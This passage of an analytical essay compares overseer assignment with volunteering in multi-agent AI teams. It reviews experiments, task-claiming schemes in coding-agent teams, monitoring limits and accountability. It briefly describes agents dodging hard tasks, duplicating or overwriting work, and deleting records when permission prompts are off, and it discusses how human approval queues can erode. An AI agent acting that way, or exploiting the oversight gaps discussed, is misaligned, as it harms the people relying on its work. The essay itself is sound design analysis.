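| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as planner, Llama 70B agents | 77 | $15.90 | 4.8 |
| Llama 70B agents without an overseer | 40 | $26.00 | 1.5 |

The researchers favour the planner because it completed more orders per dollar and left agents idle less often. But the orchestrator completed 21 more orders for an extra $11.20, or about 53 cents each, so it is the better choice if a completed order is worth more than that. Efficiency is a poor guide when a failure costs far more than the computing time needed to prevent it.

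The extra orders may also reflect Claude's greater ability rather than close control, because Claude chose every action in the first arrangement and a weaker model chose them in the second.

### Monitoring and reassignment

An overseer can check only the final result, or follow the work as it happens. Tomašev and colleagues recommend following the work for long or critical tasks, though this takes more resources. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads 10.5 thousand units on a chart as 105 thousand, which leads a purchasing agent to place rush orders for ten times the material needed. Agents typically accept another agent's output without question, so an early check on the forecast would prevent errors that checking each agent's own work would miss.

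When monitoring finds a problem, the overseer can give the subtask to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that two barely qualified agents could pass a task back and forth, and they suggest a waiting period before it can change hands again. Also, if A stops halfway through converting the payment records, B has to find out which ones A has already changed. Converting some records twice could be worse than leaving them alone, so the overseer needs a reliable log or a clean copy to start from.

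### Training an orchestrator

Developers can train an orchestrator to assign work instead of prompting a general-purpose model to do it. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to set an intermediate goal, plan the subtasks, assign them to agents and use the results to set the next goal.

A job's final result doesn't reveal which of many decisions was at fault. During training, the researchers therefore went back to individual decisions, tried alternatives from the same starting point and ran each one to the end. If *k* of the *n* runs that followed a decision succeeded, the performance reward for that decision was

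1 − B(*k* + 1, 2*n* − *k* + 2) / B(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1),

where B is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision has a higher success rate than one that failed in all *n* runs. It equals 0.5 if every run failed, 0.83 after one success in one run and 0.996 after four successes in four. A perfect record counts for more when it is longer, as it should when an overseer compares agents. Separate rewards favoured cheap execution and valid plans.

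The trained orchestrator scored highest on all seven benchmarks, which covered maths, simulated household and shopping tasks, and research questions. It beat the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 points and got 1.16 to 1.59 times the performance per cost-weighted token. It also learned to choose agents according to the task. During training, the share of calls to the weaker, cheaper agent rose from 59% to 75% on maths problems but fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks. Adding a third agent improved the orchestrator's performance, while the same kind of change made a competing system, MasRouter, perform worse.

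These rewards would need to change for high-stakes work. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so destroying the payment records would count the same as getting a maths problem wrong. Combined with a reward for saving money, this scoring could teach an orchestrator to give a dangerous subtask to the cheaper agent.

### How many agents one overseer can follow

Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to both AI and human overseers, and point out that the right number depends on the work and on how serious mistakes would be.

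For an AI overseer, the kitchen experiment gives a rough measure. The table shows the orders completed when one orchestrator chose every action.

| Orchestrator | 1 agent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 37 | 33 | 48 | 34 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 | 49 | 66 | 85 | 85 | 98 |

GPT-4o did best with four agents, while Claude was still improving at six. The limit therefore seems to depend on the model, and newer models can probably manage more. One cause of this limit is the growing record of what every agent has done. *LLM-as-Code* argues that an orchestrator overloads its context when it keeps that record as one long list. Short reports from the agents reduce the load, but they can omit details that would reveal a mistake.

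Human overseers have a different problem, which is that they get tired. Tomašev and colleagues note that checking long chains of reasoning and switching between tasks makes errors harder to spot. Their paper gives no safe number of agents per person, but a queue can build up quickly. Suppose each agent asks for approval once an hour and a person takes six minutes to review a request, both on average. Ten agents would take up all of the person's time. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about six minutes with five agents and 54 minutes with nine. A person with a long queue may start approving requests without reading them properly. Requiring approval only for irreversible steps would let the same person oversee more agents.

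A team can add layers of overseers, but each extra layer puts the top overseer further from the work. If an orchestrator assigns a subtask to an agent that hands part of it to another agent, the orchestrator may see only the middle agent's summary.

Relying on one overseer also creates a single point of failure. If it stops working, nobody hands out or reassigns the remaining subtasks. A mistaken overseer may be harder to detect than one that has stopped. Reid and colleagues point out that splitting the work badly or choosing the wrong agent affects everyone downstream, and that the agents usually can't see the whole job. Suppose the orchestrator misunderstands partial refunds and puts the same wrong rule into the instructions for converting the records and for testing the result. The conversion will pass the test despite the error. A checker who works from the original request, without seeing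 the orchestrator's instructions, is much more likely to notice the mistake.

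## Experiments that compare volunteering with assignment

A few controlled experiments have compared volunteering with assignment by an overseer on the same jobs. Volunteering did better in some and assignment in others. The arrangement that did better often had another advantage, such as more helpers per request or being able to see finished work, so it's hard to tell how much the arrangement itself mattered.

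### When helpers know more than the overseer

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on questions they can answer only after finding the right data files. A language model sorted the files into groups by name and gave each group to a file agent, which studied its files before any question arrived. Another helper could search the web. A main agent then had ten actions to plan, run code, ask for help and write a program that computed the answer.

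In the volunteering version, the main agent posted its request on a shared board. Every helper read the request and decided whether it could contribute, without seeing the other replies. In the assignment version, the main agent chose one helper by name and sent the request only to it. The table gives the average scores on three benchmarks.

| Model | Volunteering | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 7.9% | 5.0% |
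| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 31.4% | 27.6% |

The benchmarks contain 448 questions. If every question counts equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 33% with volunteers and 29% with assignment, a difference of roughly 19 questions. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to +10 points, so this result could be due to chance. But the other models also scored higher with volunteers. Across four models and eight sets of questions, volunteering scored higher in 23 of the 32 comparisons, lower in four and the same in five.

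The most likely explanation is that the file agents had information about their own files that the main agent lacked. To call the right helper by name, the main agent had to guess where the data was. On the archaeology questions, which had only five files, the two arrangements tied with every model. On the astronomy questions, which had 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 8.5% to 18.0% when helpers volunteered. That fits the explanation, but there were only 12 astronomy questions, so the gain is about one more correct answer.

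Volunteering didn't always lead to better choices of files. Salemi and colleagues compared the files that Gemini 2.5 Pro's final programs used with the files they should have used. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls if a program misses files it needs or uses files it doesn't.

| Questions | F1, volunteering | F1, assignment | Answer score, volunteering | Answer score, assignment |
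|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.59 | 0.39 | 39.3% | 32.8% |
| Legal | 0.30 | 0.45 | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| Wildfire | 0.50 | 0.58 | 62.9% | 59.0% |
| Average of the three benchmarks | 0.56 | 0.51 | 28.5% | 24.0% |

On the legal questions, the average share of chosen files that were correct fell from 49% to 30% with volunteers. Some helpers may have offered files that only looked relevant. The answers were no worse, probably because a wrong offer did little harm. Volunteers supplied only information, such as a sample of the data and code to load it. The main agent could test the code or ignore the offer, although its instructions told it to trust the replies. But if an agent volunteers to convert payment records and delete the originals, nobody can ignore its mistake afterwards.

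The volunteering version also got more help from each action. The main agent had ten actions in both versions, but one post reached every helper, while a call by name reached only one. One of the benchmarks had its files spread over 26 groups, so an assigning agent couldn't have consulted every file agent even if it had used all ten actions to do so. In an example from Salemi and colleagues, three of eight helpers answered a single post and together supplied all the files the question required. An assigning agent would have used three actions to get those replies, even if it had known whom to ask.

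Because of the extra help, volunteering cost about 1.8 times as much as assignment on a sample of 50 questions, though it took about as long. A fairer comparison would give the overseer the same budget and let it call several helpers at once.

Assigned helpers could also decline work they couldn't do. The file agents' instructions, which were the same in both versions, told them to state whether they could help. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking every agent than for letting agents refuse.

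When no agent has private information, asking every agent may only add computation. In Han and Zhang's blackboard system, all the agents read the same board. Han and Zhang removed the control unit that normally picks which agents act and told the agents to decide for themselves whether to respond.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, control unit picks | Accuracy, agents decide | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
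| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.2% | 85.5% | 3.7 times |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54.0% | 53.5% | 4.5 times |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 72.6% | 72.8% | 2.9 times |

Accuracy hardly changed, with a difference of four questions out of 1,140 on general knowledge. The control unit avoided using resources on contributions that made no difference, but it didn't choose better contributors than the agents would have chosen themselves.

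### When agents can see finished work

Volunteers may also do better if they know what the rest of the team has already done. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested this with artificial business tasks, such as planning a change of security systems or settling a dispute between a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance chief. She compared four main protocols, or sets of rules for dividing the work:

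- Coordinator: one agent analyses the task and gives the others their roles. They then work in parallel.
- Sequential: agents act in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of the agents before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
- Broadcast: all the agents announce the roles they intend to take. After reading the announcements, they make their final choices.
- Shared: agents can see who took which role in earlier tasks, but they all choose at the same time.

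In a pilot, eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini tried each protocol. A different language model graded their solutions from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. Dochkina added the four grades and divided by 16, so scores range from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | Score | Average grade (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 2.9 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 2.6 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | 2.0 |
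| Shared | 0.503 | 2.0 |

Agents that chose their roles in turn did best, but the coordinator clearly beat both protocols in which agents chose simultaneously. Dochkina attributes the Shared protocol's low score to agents duplicating roles because they couldn't see what the others were doing. Having agents announce their intentions first made almost no difference.

She then repeated the comparison between Sequential and Coordinator with 16 agents and three stronger models.

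| Model | Sequential | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

The advantage of taking turns held for all three. This replication didn't include simultaneous choice, so the evidence that a coordinator beats unstructured volunteering comes from one small model.

Agents in the winning protocol chose their own roles and saw one another's finished work. The coordinator's agents worked in parallel, so they couldn't fill gaps or correct mistakes in one another's output. Seeing finished work may explain the whole difference in performance. A coordinator could provide the same advantage by assigning one role at a time and passing on the results so far, but Dochkina doesn't report testing this.

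Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of choosing roles. Eight agents worked either in fixed roles or in roles they chose themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free choice (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that only sufficiently capable models benefit from organising themselves and that weaker ones need a fixed structure. But GLM-5 is also one of the three "strong" models in the replication, where it gained 12% when agents chose their roles in turn. Perhaps GLM-5 chooses badly without information but reasonably well after reading what other agents have done. If so, whether a model benefits from free choice depends on the protocol as well as the model's capability.

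Her remarks about abstention are harder to reconcile. She reports that models below the threshold sit out too often and leave parts of the task undone. Yet in her figures, Claude sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%, which suggests that the weaker model volunteered too readily. According to the text, 38 of the 60 agents (63%) that contributed nothing in one experiment under the Sequential protocol had withdrawn by choice, but the accompanying chart shows 38%. The study therefore doesn't establish whether weaker volunteers hold back too much or too little.

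The scores also call for caution because Dochkina generated the tasks artificially and used a language model as the only judge. She notes that the model may prefer longer answers. Such a judge can also rate a migration plan as accurate, complete and practical even if the plan would fail when carried out.

### The cost of dividing work without an overseer

Programming tasks allow a more objective test, because each piece of code either works or doesn't. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents jobs such as building a library of mathematical functions. Each job had 20 subtasks, and all the agents on a team were copies of one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment and let the agents choose them in the other.

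The median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when subtasks were assigned in advance, but 0.88 times as fast when agents chose their own.

Some of the shortfall has nothing to do with who chooses. If a share *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from *s* agents to

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The researchers built jobs with *p* at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which limit five agents to speedups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. No arrangement can make a team fast when most subtasks have to wait for earlier ones. But both experiments used the same kinds of jobs, so this limit doesn't explain why volunteering was slower.

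Distributed computing theory offers an explanation. Agents that divide the work among themselves must exchange more messages and may change the same file at the same time. Fixed assignments avoid most of these problems, but one slow agent can hold up everyone else. Mieczkowski and colleagues observed both kinds of problem in their teams.

Their design favoured assignment in two ways. The agents were copies of one model, equally suited to every subtask, so volunteering couldn't improve the match between agents and work. The researchers who made the assignments had also designed the dependencies between subtasks, whereas a real orchestrator would need time to work them out and would sometimes get them wrong. The experiment measures the drawbacks of volunteering in a setting where it has no benefits, while Salemi and colleagues tested a situation in which the volunteers' knowledge was valuable.

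Agents can sometimes avoid clashes without discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated teams of two to six robots that each had to reach a different goal on a map with obstacles. When robots chose the same goal, each one separately named the robot that should have it. If they all named the same robot, that robot got the goal. Otherwise they waited one step and tried again, and if they still disagreed, a random draw decided.

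A robot that volunteers for a goal only because it is the closest can slow the team down. Suppose robot 1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. The team finishes in eight steps if robot 1 takes G and robot 2 takes H, but in five if they swap.

Sinishaw and colleagues tested seven fairly small open models on 100 maps, with five trials per map. Depending on the model, the robots agreed on the first attempt in 61% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 99% (Gemma 4 12B) of conflicts. The table shows the average number of steps the whole team needed when the robots decided who got the goal, and when a fixed rule always gave it to the robot with the lowest number.

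| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Steps, robots decide | Steps, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 13.8 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 15.4 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 17.4 | 18.3 |

All seven models beat the fixed rule on average, but the rule ignored distances, which makes it a very weak overseer. A program that calculated the best assignment from the same distances would average about 13.2 steps, better than any of the models. Letting agents settle conflicts themselves is therefore most attractive when they can't reach such a program, for example when communication is unreliable.

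The robots also had an easier decision than most volunteers. They could read every robot's distances in the prompt, much as nodes in the Contract Net Protocol could look up their own sensors. They didn't have to predict whether they would succeed, and a disagreement delayed them by only a step or two. If two agents both believed the payment conversion was theirs and neither waited, both could write to the database. Even if this happened as rarely as Gemma 4 12B's disagreements, about one time in a hundred, the team would need a lock that lets only one agent write at a time.

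### How errors spread through a team

An overseer can also check the work before passing it on. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined how different kinds of team handle errors, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks that included financial analysis, office work and software repair. The study varied how the agents worked together and kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same.

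In an independent team, agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator split the work and reviewed the results. In a decentralised team, agents debated one another over several rounds. A hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Average success rate |
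|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The amplification figures estimate, from the text that the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figure of 4.4 for centralised teams doesn't mean that they failed 4.4 times as often as a single agent. Centralised and decentralised teams completed nearly the same share of tasks, and both were close to a single agent. Kim and colleagues also found that amplification didn't significantly predict success on its own once they accounted for the other features of a team. They used a single figure for each arrangement across all six benchmarks, so the measure can't show whether errors spread differently in different kinds of work.

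The types of error give somewhat better support for central checking. Agents left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams, compared with 11.2% in decentralised ones. Centralised teams also had fewer contradictions (9.1% against 11.5%) and coordination breakdowns (1.8% against 3.2%), but the same rate of accumulated numerical errors (18.3%). An orchestrator that reads every agent's work is well placed to notice that one agent has forgotten the special treatment of partial refunds, but less likely to notice that each agent has rounded the amounts slightly wrongly.

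The study is only indirect evidence about volunteering, because agents in the decentralised teams debated to reach a shared answer and none volunteered for a subtask. It compares ways of checking and combining work more than ways of handing it out.

In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues built centralised teams from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family and ran them on a web research benchmark. In all three model families, teams scored 2 to 5 points higher when the weaker model was the orchestrator and the stronger one did the work than when the roles were reversed. Differences that small could be chance on 100 tasks, but they suggest that a team with one excellent agent should consider giving it the dangerous subtask instead of the overseer's job.

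The most robust finding was that extra agents help less as a single agent gets better. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to bring no benefit or do harm. An agent given a high-stakes subtask, such as work on the payment database, should succeed at least half the time, so these subtasks will usually fall in the range where a larger team is least useful. One good agent and a separate check may be a better use of the money.

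### Rare and irreversible failures

None of these experiments measured how often each arrangement leads to a rare, costly and irreversible failure. A wrong answer about a data file, a weak plan, a slow team and a late robot are all failures that somebody can put right by trying again. The researchers then averaged over many such failures, which can hide the difference that matters most. Suppose two arrangements had these results on the payment conversion:

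| Arrangement | Completed | Failed, records intact | Records destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Assignment | 88% | 11.5% | 0.5% |

An experiment that counted only completed conversions would favour volunteering by five points. But if a completed conversion is worth 1, a harmless failure 0 and the loss of the records −49, volunteering scores −0.05 on average and assignment scores 0.64. These figures are invented. Real ones might show the same split or favour volunteering on both measures, and the published experiments can't rule out either possibility.

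Testing whether volunteering or assignment leads to fewer harmful actions would take larger experiments. Researchers would need roughly 900 runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 0.5% at the usual significance level. Salemi and colleagues had 448 questions per model, and Dochkina's replication had 120 tasks per model. The tasks would also need to include a harmful action that agents could take, such as deleting records from a disposable copy of a database.

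These comparisons also left out much of what makes the choice difficult. The overseers had no measured success rates to use in choosing agents, though that information would have helped them most. No volunteer had to state a probability of success and meet a required level of confidence. The volunteers also had no incentive to exaggerate, because they gained nothing from being chosen.

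## How large teams of coding agents divide their work

A company that runs hundreds of agents on one programming job may not want to collect and compare bids for every subtask. Some companies instead let agents volunteer by claiming tasks from a shared list, and the first agent to claim a task gets it.

When agents claim their own tasks, they may leave some unclaimed, duplicate work on others, or both. If 16 agents each pick one of 16 tasks at random, without seeing one another's choices, they cover only about ten tasks on average.

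Four first-hand accounts describe how teams divide their work. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes teams at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes a 16-agent team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents a feature of the company's programming tool as it stood in October 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a mathematical proof.

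| Team | Where the tasks are | What stops a double claim | Who can reassign | What happens to an unclaimed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's first design | One shared file | A lock, later a check for recent changes | No agent in charge | It stays on the list |
| C compiler | Failing tests, plus a text file for each claimed task | Git, which accepts only the first claim | No agent in charge | It waits until an agent notices it |
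| Claude Code | A folder on the user's computer | A file lock | The lead agent or the user | The next free agent takes it, unless the lead ends the job first |
| 1,000-agent proof | A shared database | Database transactions | The lead agent | The lead can assign it |

Git, which programmers use to merge their changes, rejects an update from an outdated copy, so the second agent to claim a task has to fetch the first agent's claim before continuing. A database transaction applies either all of its changes or none, which can prevent two agents from both becoming the owner of a task.

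None of these mechanisms checks whether the agent suits the task. Suppose agents A, B and C are equally likely to be free when the payment conversion comes up, and a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good. Their expected values are −0.5, +0.5 and −1.0, so letting whichever agent is free claim the job gives an average of about −0.33, compared with +0.5 if an overseer assigns it to B. Claiming is better suited to tasks that any agent on the team can do, or where a test will catch bad work before it causes harm.

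### Hard tasks that nobody takes

Cursor's first team had no overseer. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Agents were supposed to hold a lock while changing the file, but some held it for too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents worked at the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. By Amdahl's law, 20 agents would be that slow if they had to work one at a time for 30% to 47% of the job.

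The team then let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin reports that no agent took responsibility for hard problems, and that work continued for long periods without progress.

Cursor's next design gave agents separate roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Workers complete their tasks without coordinating with one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether the team should continue. According to Lin, this design solved most of the coordination problems and allowed hundreds of workers to share one project.

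That is weaker evidence for assignment than it seems, because Lin writes that workers "pick up" tasks, so they may still have been claiming them. The important change may have been planners breaking hard problems into pieces a worker could finish. Lin also considers the wording of the prompts more important than the models or the software around them, and he doesn't report testing the new roles with everything else held constant.

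The agents' most widely noticed result was a web browser of more than a million lines of code, which they wrote in about a week. Cursor's chief executive said that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). That is impressive for a browser, but the same level of reliability would be disastrous in a payment system.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The neglect of hard tasks resembles the volunteer's dilemma, a game that Diekmann introduced in 1985. Each of *n* players can act at a cost *c*, and if at least one does, every player gains *b*. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies a version of the game to people escaping from a room. In that version, a volunteer always gets *b* − *c*, and a bystander gets *b* if somebody else helps and nothing otherwise.

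Suppose every player holds back with the same probability *q*. In equilibrium, acting and holding back must be equally attractive, which gives

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹),

so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). The chance that all *n* players hold back is therefore

*q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The table gives the results when acting costs a fifth of what it gains, with percentages rounded.

| Agents | Chance that a given agent acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
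|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 33% | 51% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 32% | 48% |

In equilibrium, each agent in a larger team is less likely to act, and the task is more likely to go undone. Too many agents can also act, and in a team of ten, two or more do so about half the time. Exactly one agent acts in only about a third of cases, whatever the size of the team.

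High stakes can make agents more or less likely to volunteer. A larger benefit makes volunteering more attractive, but if an agent that tries and fails is blamed, a difficult task also has a larger downside. If that downside were 80% as large as the benefit, ten agents would leave the task undone 78% of the time.

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which people volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Those experiments typically didn't find that larger groups left the job undone more often, though the theory predicts that too.

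The model fits software agents that decide at the same time, can't see one another's choices and have something to lose by acting. Copies of one AI model on a company's team don't pay for the computing time they use, so they may have nothing to lose, although a prompt or training scheme that penalised failed tasks could change that. Agents that share a task list also get more than one chance to take a task, because a task that everyone has passed over stays on the list. This should make permanent neglect less likely than in a game played once.

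The calculation also assumes that agents choose independently, but copies of a model with the same prompt may all make the same choice. If ten agents always made the same choice and acted 16% of the time, none of them would act in 84% of cases and all ten would act in the rest.

The closest test on language models concerns diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less when others are present. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) compared several agent designs meant to imitate people. With one design, nearly all the agents took responsibility at every group size. With another, the share fell from 100% to 62% and then 38% as the group grew, much as it did with people. Rank also mattered, as some agents in leading roles passed on the responsibility by giving commands, while others acted themselves. These percentages probably don't carry over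 to coding teams, since the agents were playing human characters. But the difference between designs suggests that an agent's tendency to hold back depends partly on how its developer builds it.

Cursor's agents may have avoided hard tasks for a reason unrelated to working in a group. An agent told to make progress might prefer tasks it can finish quickly even when it works alone. Giving the same task list to a single agent would help test this, but Lin doesn't report doing so.

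There is better evidence that a leader can help a group that has stalled. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of users whose agents had to share something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. When agents shared a budget, naming a leader and clearly stating priorities improved the results. But these agents served different people, whereas agents on a coding team normally work towards the same goal.

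### Sixteen agents on one bug

Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions for a processor. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000.

Agents chose their own tasks, without an orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder, and removed the file after merging its changes. Agents usually chose what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. This worked well while many unrelated tests were failing. With 200 failing tests, for example, 16 agents choosing at random would cover more than 15 different ones on average, even without claiming them first.

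Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling it was one giant task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. A lock couldn't prevent this, because it only keeps two agents from claiming the same named task, and nobody had split the job into separate tasks.

Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, an agent could switch more files to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files. Afterwards, the agents still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

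The agents hadn't split the work themselves, so a person did it for them. Carlini also assigned some jobs directly, including merging duplicate code, speeding up the compiler and writing documentation. An agent that always looks for the next obvious problem might never choose these jobs.

Relying on tests leaves another gap. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. If no test covers partial refunds, no failure will prompt an agent to work on them, and a list of claimed tasks will look complete without them.

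### A lead agent and a shared list

Claude Code's agent teams combine claiming with assignment. A lead agent creates the tasks and can assign each one to a particular teammate. A teammate that finishes its work can claim the next unassigned task if the tasks it depends on are complete. The lead can reassign work if a teammate gets stuck. The feature is experimental, and users have to turn it on.

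Anthropic's list of problems shows that having an overseer doesn't guarantee every task gets done. Teammates sometimes forget to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it until the user or the lead steps in. The lead sometimes starts doing the work itself, or ends the job while tasks remain. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* also quotes Anthropic's warning that agents without detailed task descriptions can "duplicate work, leave gaps".

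Even with locks on tasks, two agents working on different tasks can still overwrite each other's changes to the same file. Anthropic therefore advises users to give each agent its own set of files.

The user can tell the lead agent which teammate should take a high-stakes subtask, so that it doesn't go to whichever agent is free. The user can also have a teammate write a plan before it changes anything, but Claude Code approves that plan automatically, without the lead reviewing it, so the plan isn't an independent check.

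Permission prompts are a stronger safeguard because only the user can answer them. But teammates normally start with the lead's permission settings, so if the user has turned off prompts for the lead, the agent that claims the payment conversion can delete the original records without asking anyone. A user can also add a script that prevents a task from being marked complete until it passes a check. Such a script could keep the conversion blocked until a rehearsal succeeds.

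### From dozens of agents to a thousand

Some of the largest jobs agent teams have done are mathematical proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in the proof-checking language Lean over 11 days.

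Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by a team that included members of DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could use the graph to find unproved parts that were ready to work on. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them.

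The graph may not be the only reason for the agents' success, because Prove2Me also made proofs faster to check and earlier results easier to find. The graph showed which statements were ready, and one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which of them mattered most, for example by asking them to finish a particular theorem soon.

In November, Martin and colleagues described a second proof of the theorem, which a lead agent and 999 helpers wrote without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. The researchers told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

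The team finished in 28.7 hours. If the lead had dealt with its helpers one at a time, it would have had about 103 seconds for each. Much of the routine distribution of tasks therefore probably happened through database claims, even though the team nominally had an overseer.

The new team used a third as many output tokens as the old one and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But it also had a newer model, 47 proved results from the earlier project and a list of 59 intermediate milestones. These advantages make it unclear how much of the difference came from having a lead, especially since the milestones meant the problem was already partly split up.

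Proofs are also unusually safe to share out this way because Lean rejects invalid ones, so an unsuitable volunteer wastes only time and computing power. The agents had no internet access, and a separate program checked every command and file edit before it took effect.

### When a claim should end

An agent can fail while it holds a claim on a task, as some of Cursor's agents did, and the task is then stuck until the claim ends. Distributed systems commonly let claims expire after a set time so that another agent can take over. If the first agent is still working when its claim expires, two agents may do the same work, but for a proof that is usually the worst result.

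An automatic expiry could be dangerous for the payment conversion. If the first agent is only slow, a second would start converting records that the first is still changing. An overseer should instead confirm that the first agent has stopped and withdraw its database access before reassigning the task.

Cursor's second method, which rejects outdated updates to the task list, prevents a double conversion only if each agent must record its claim before it starts work on the payment records. If agents update the list afterwards, the system detects the conflict only after both have changed the data.

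## Who is accountable when a subtask fails

Suppose agent A gets the payment conversion, mishandles the partial refunds and deletes the original records. Nobody notices until customers complain three months later. People who then ask who is responsible may mean any of three things:

- The cause is the action that turned a success into a failure, such as the faulty code that A wrote for partial refunds.
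- The breached duty is something that somebody should have done and didn't, such as rehearsing the conversion on a copy.
- Answerability is the obligation to explain the failure, repair the damage or pay for it.

Causing a loss, neglecting a duty and having to deal with customers can fall on different parties. If A's brief never mentioned partial refunds, A caused the loss without ignoring any instruction. A manager who skipped the rehearsal neglected a duty, and would have done so even if the conversion had worked. The company has to deal with its customers no matter who made the mistake.

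An AI agent can cause a subtask to fail, but under present law it can't be held accountable for the failure. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents lack legal personhood, so a customer can't sue one. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The definitions in *Article 14*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of part of the Act, limit both roles to people, companies, public authorities and other bodies.

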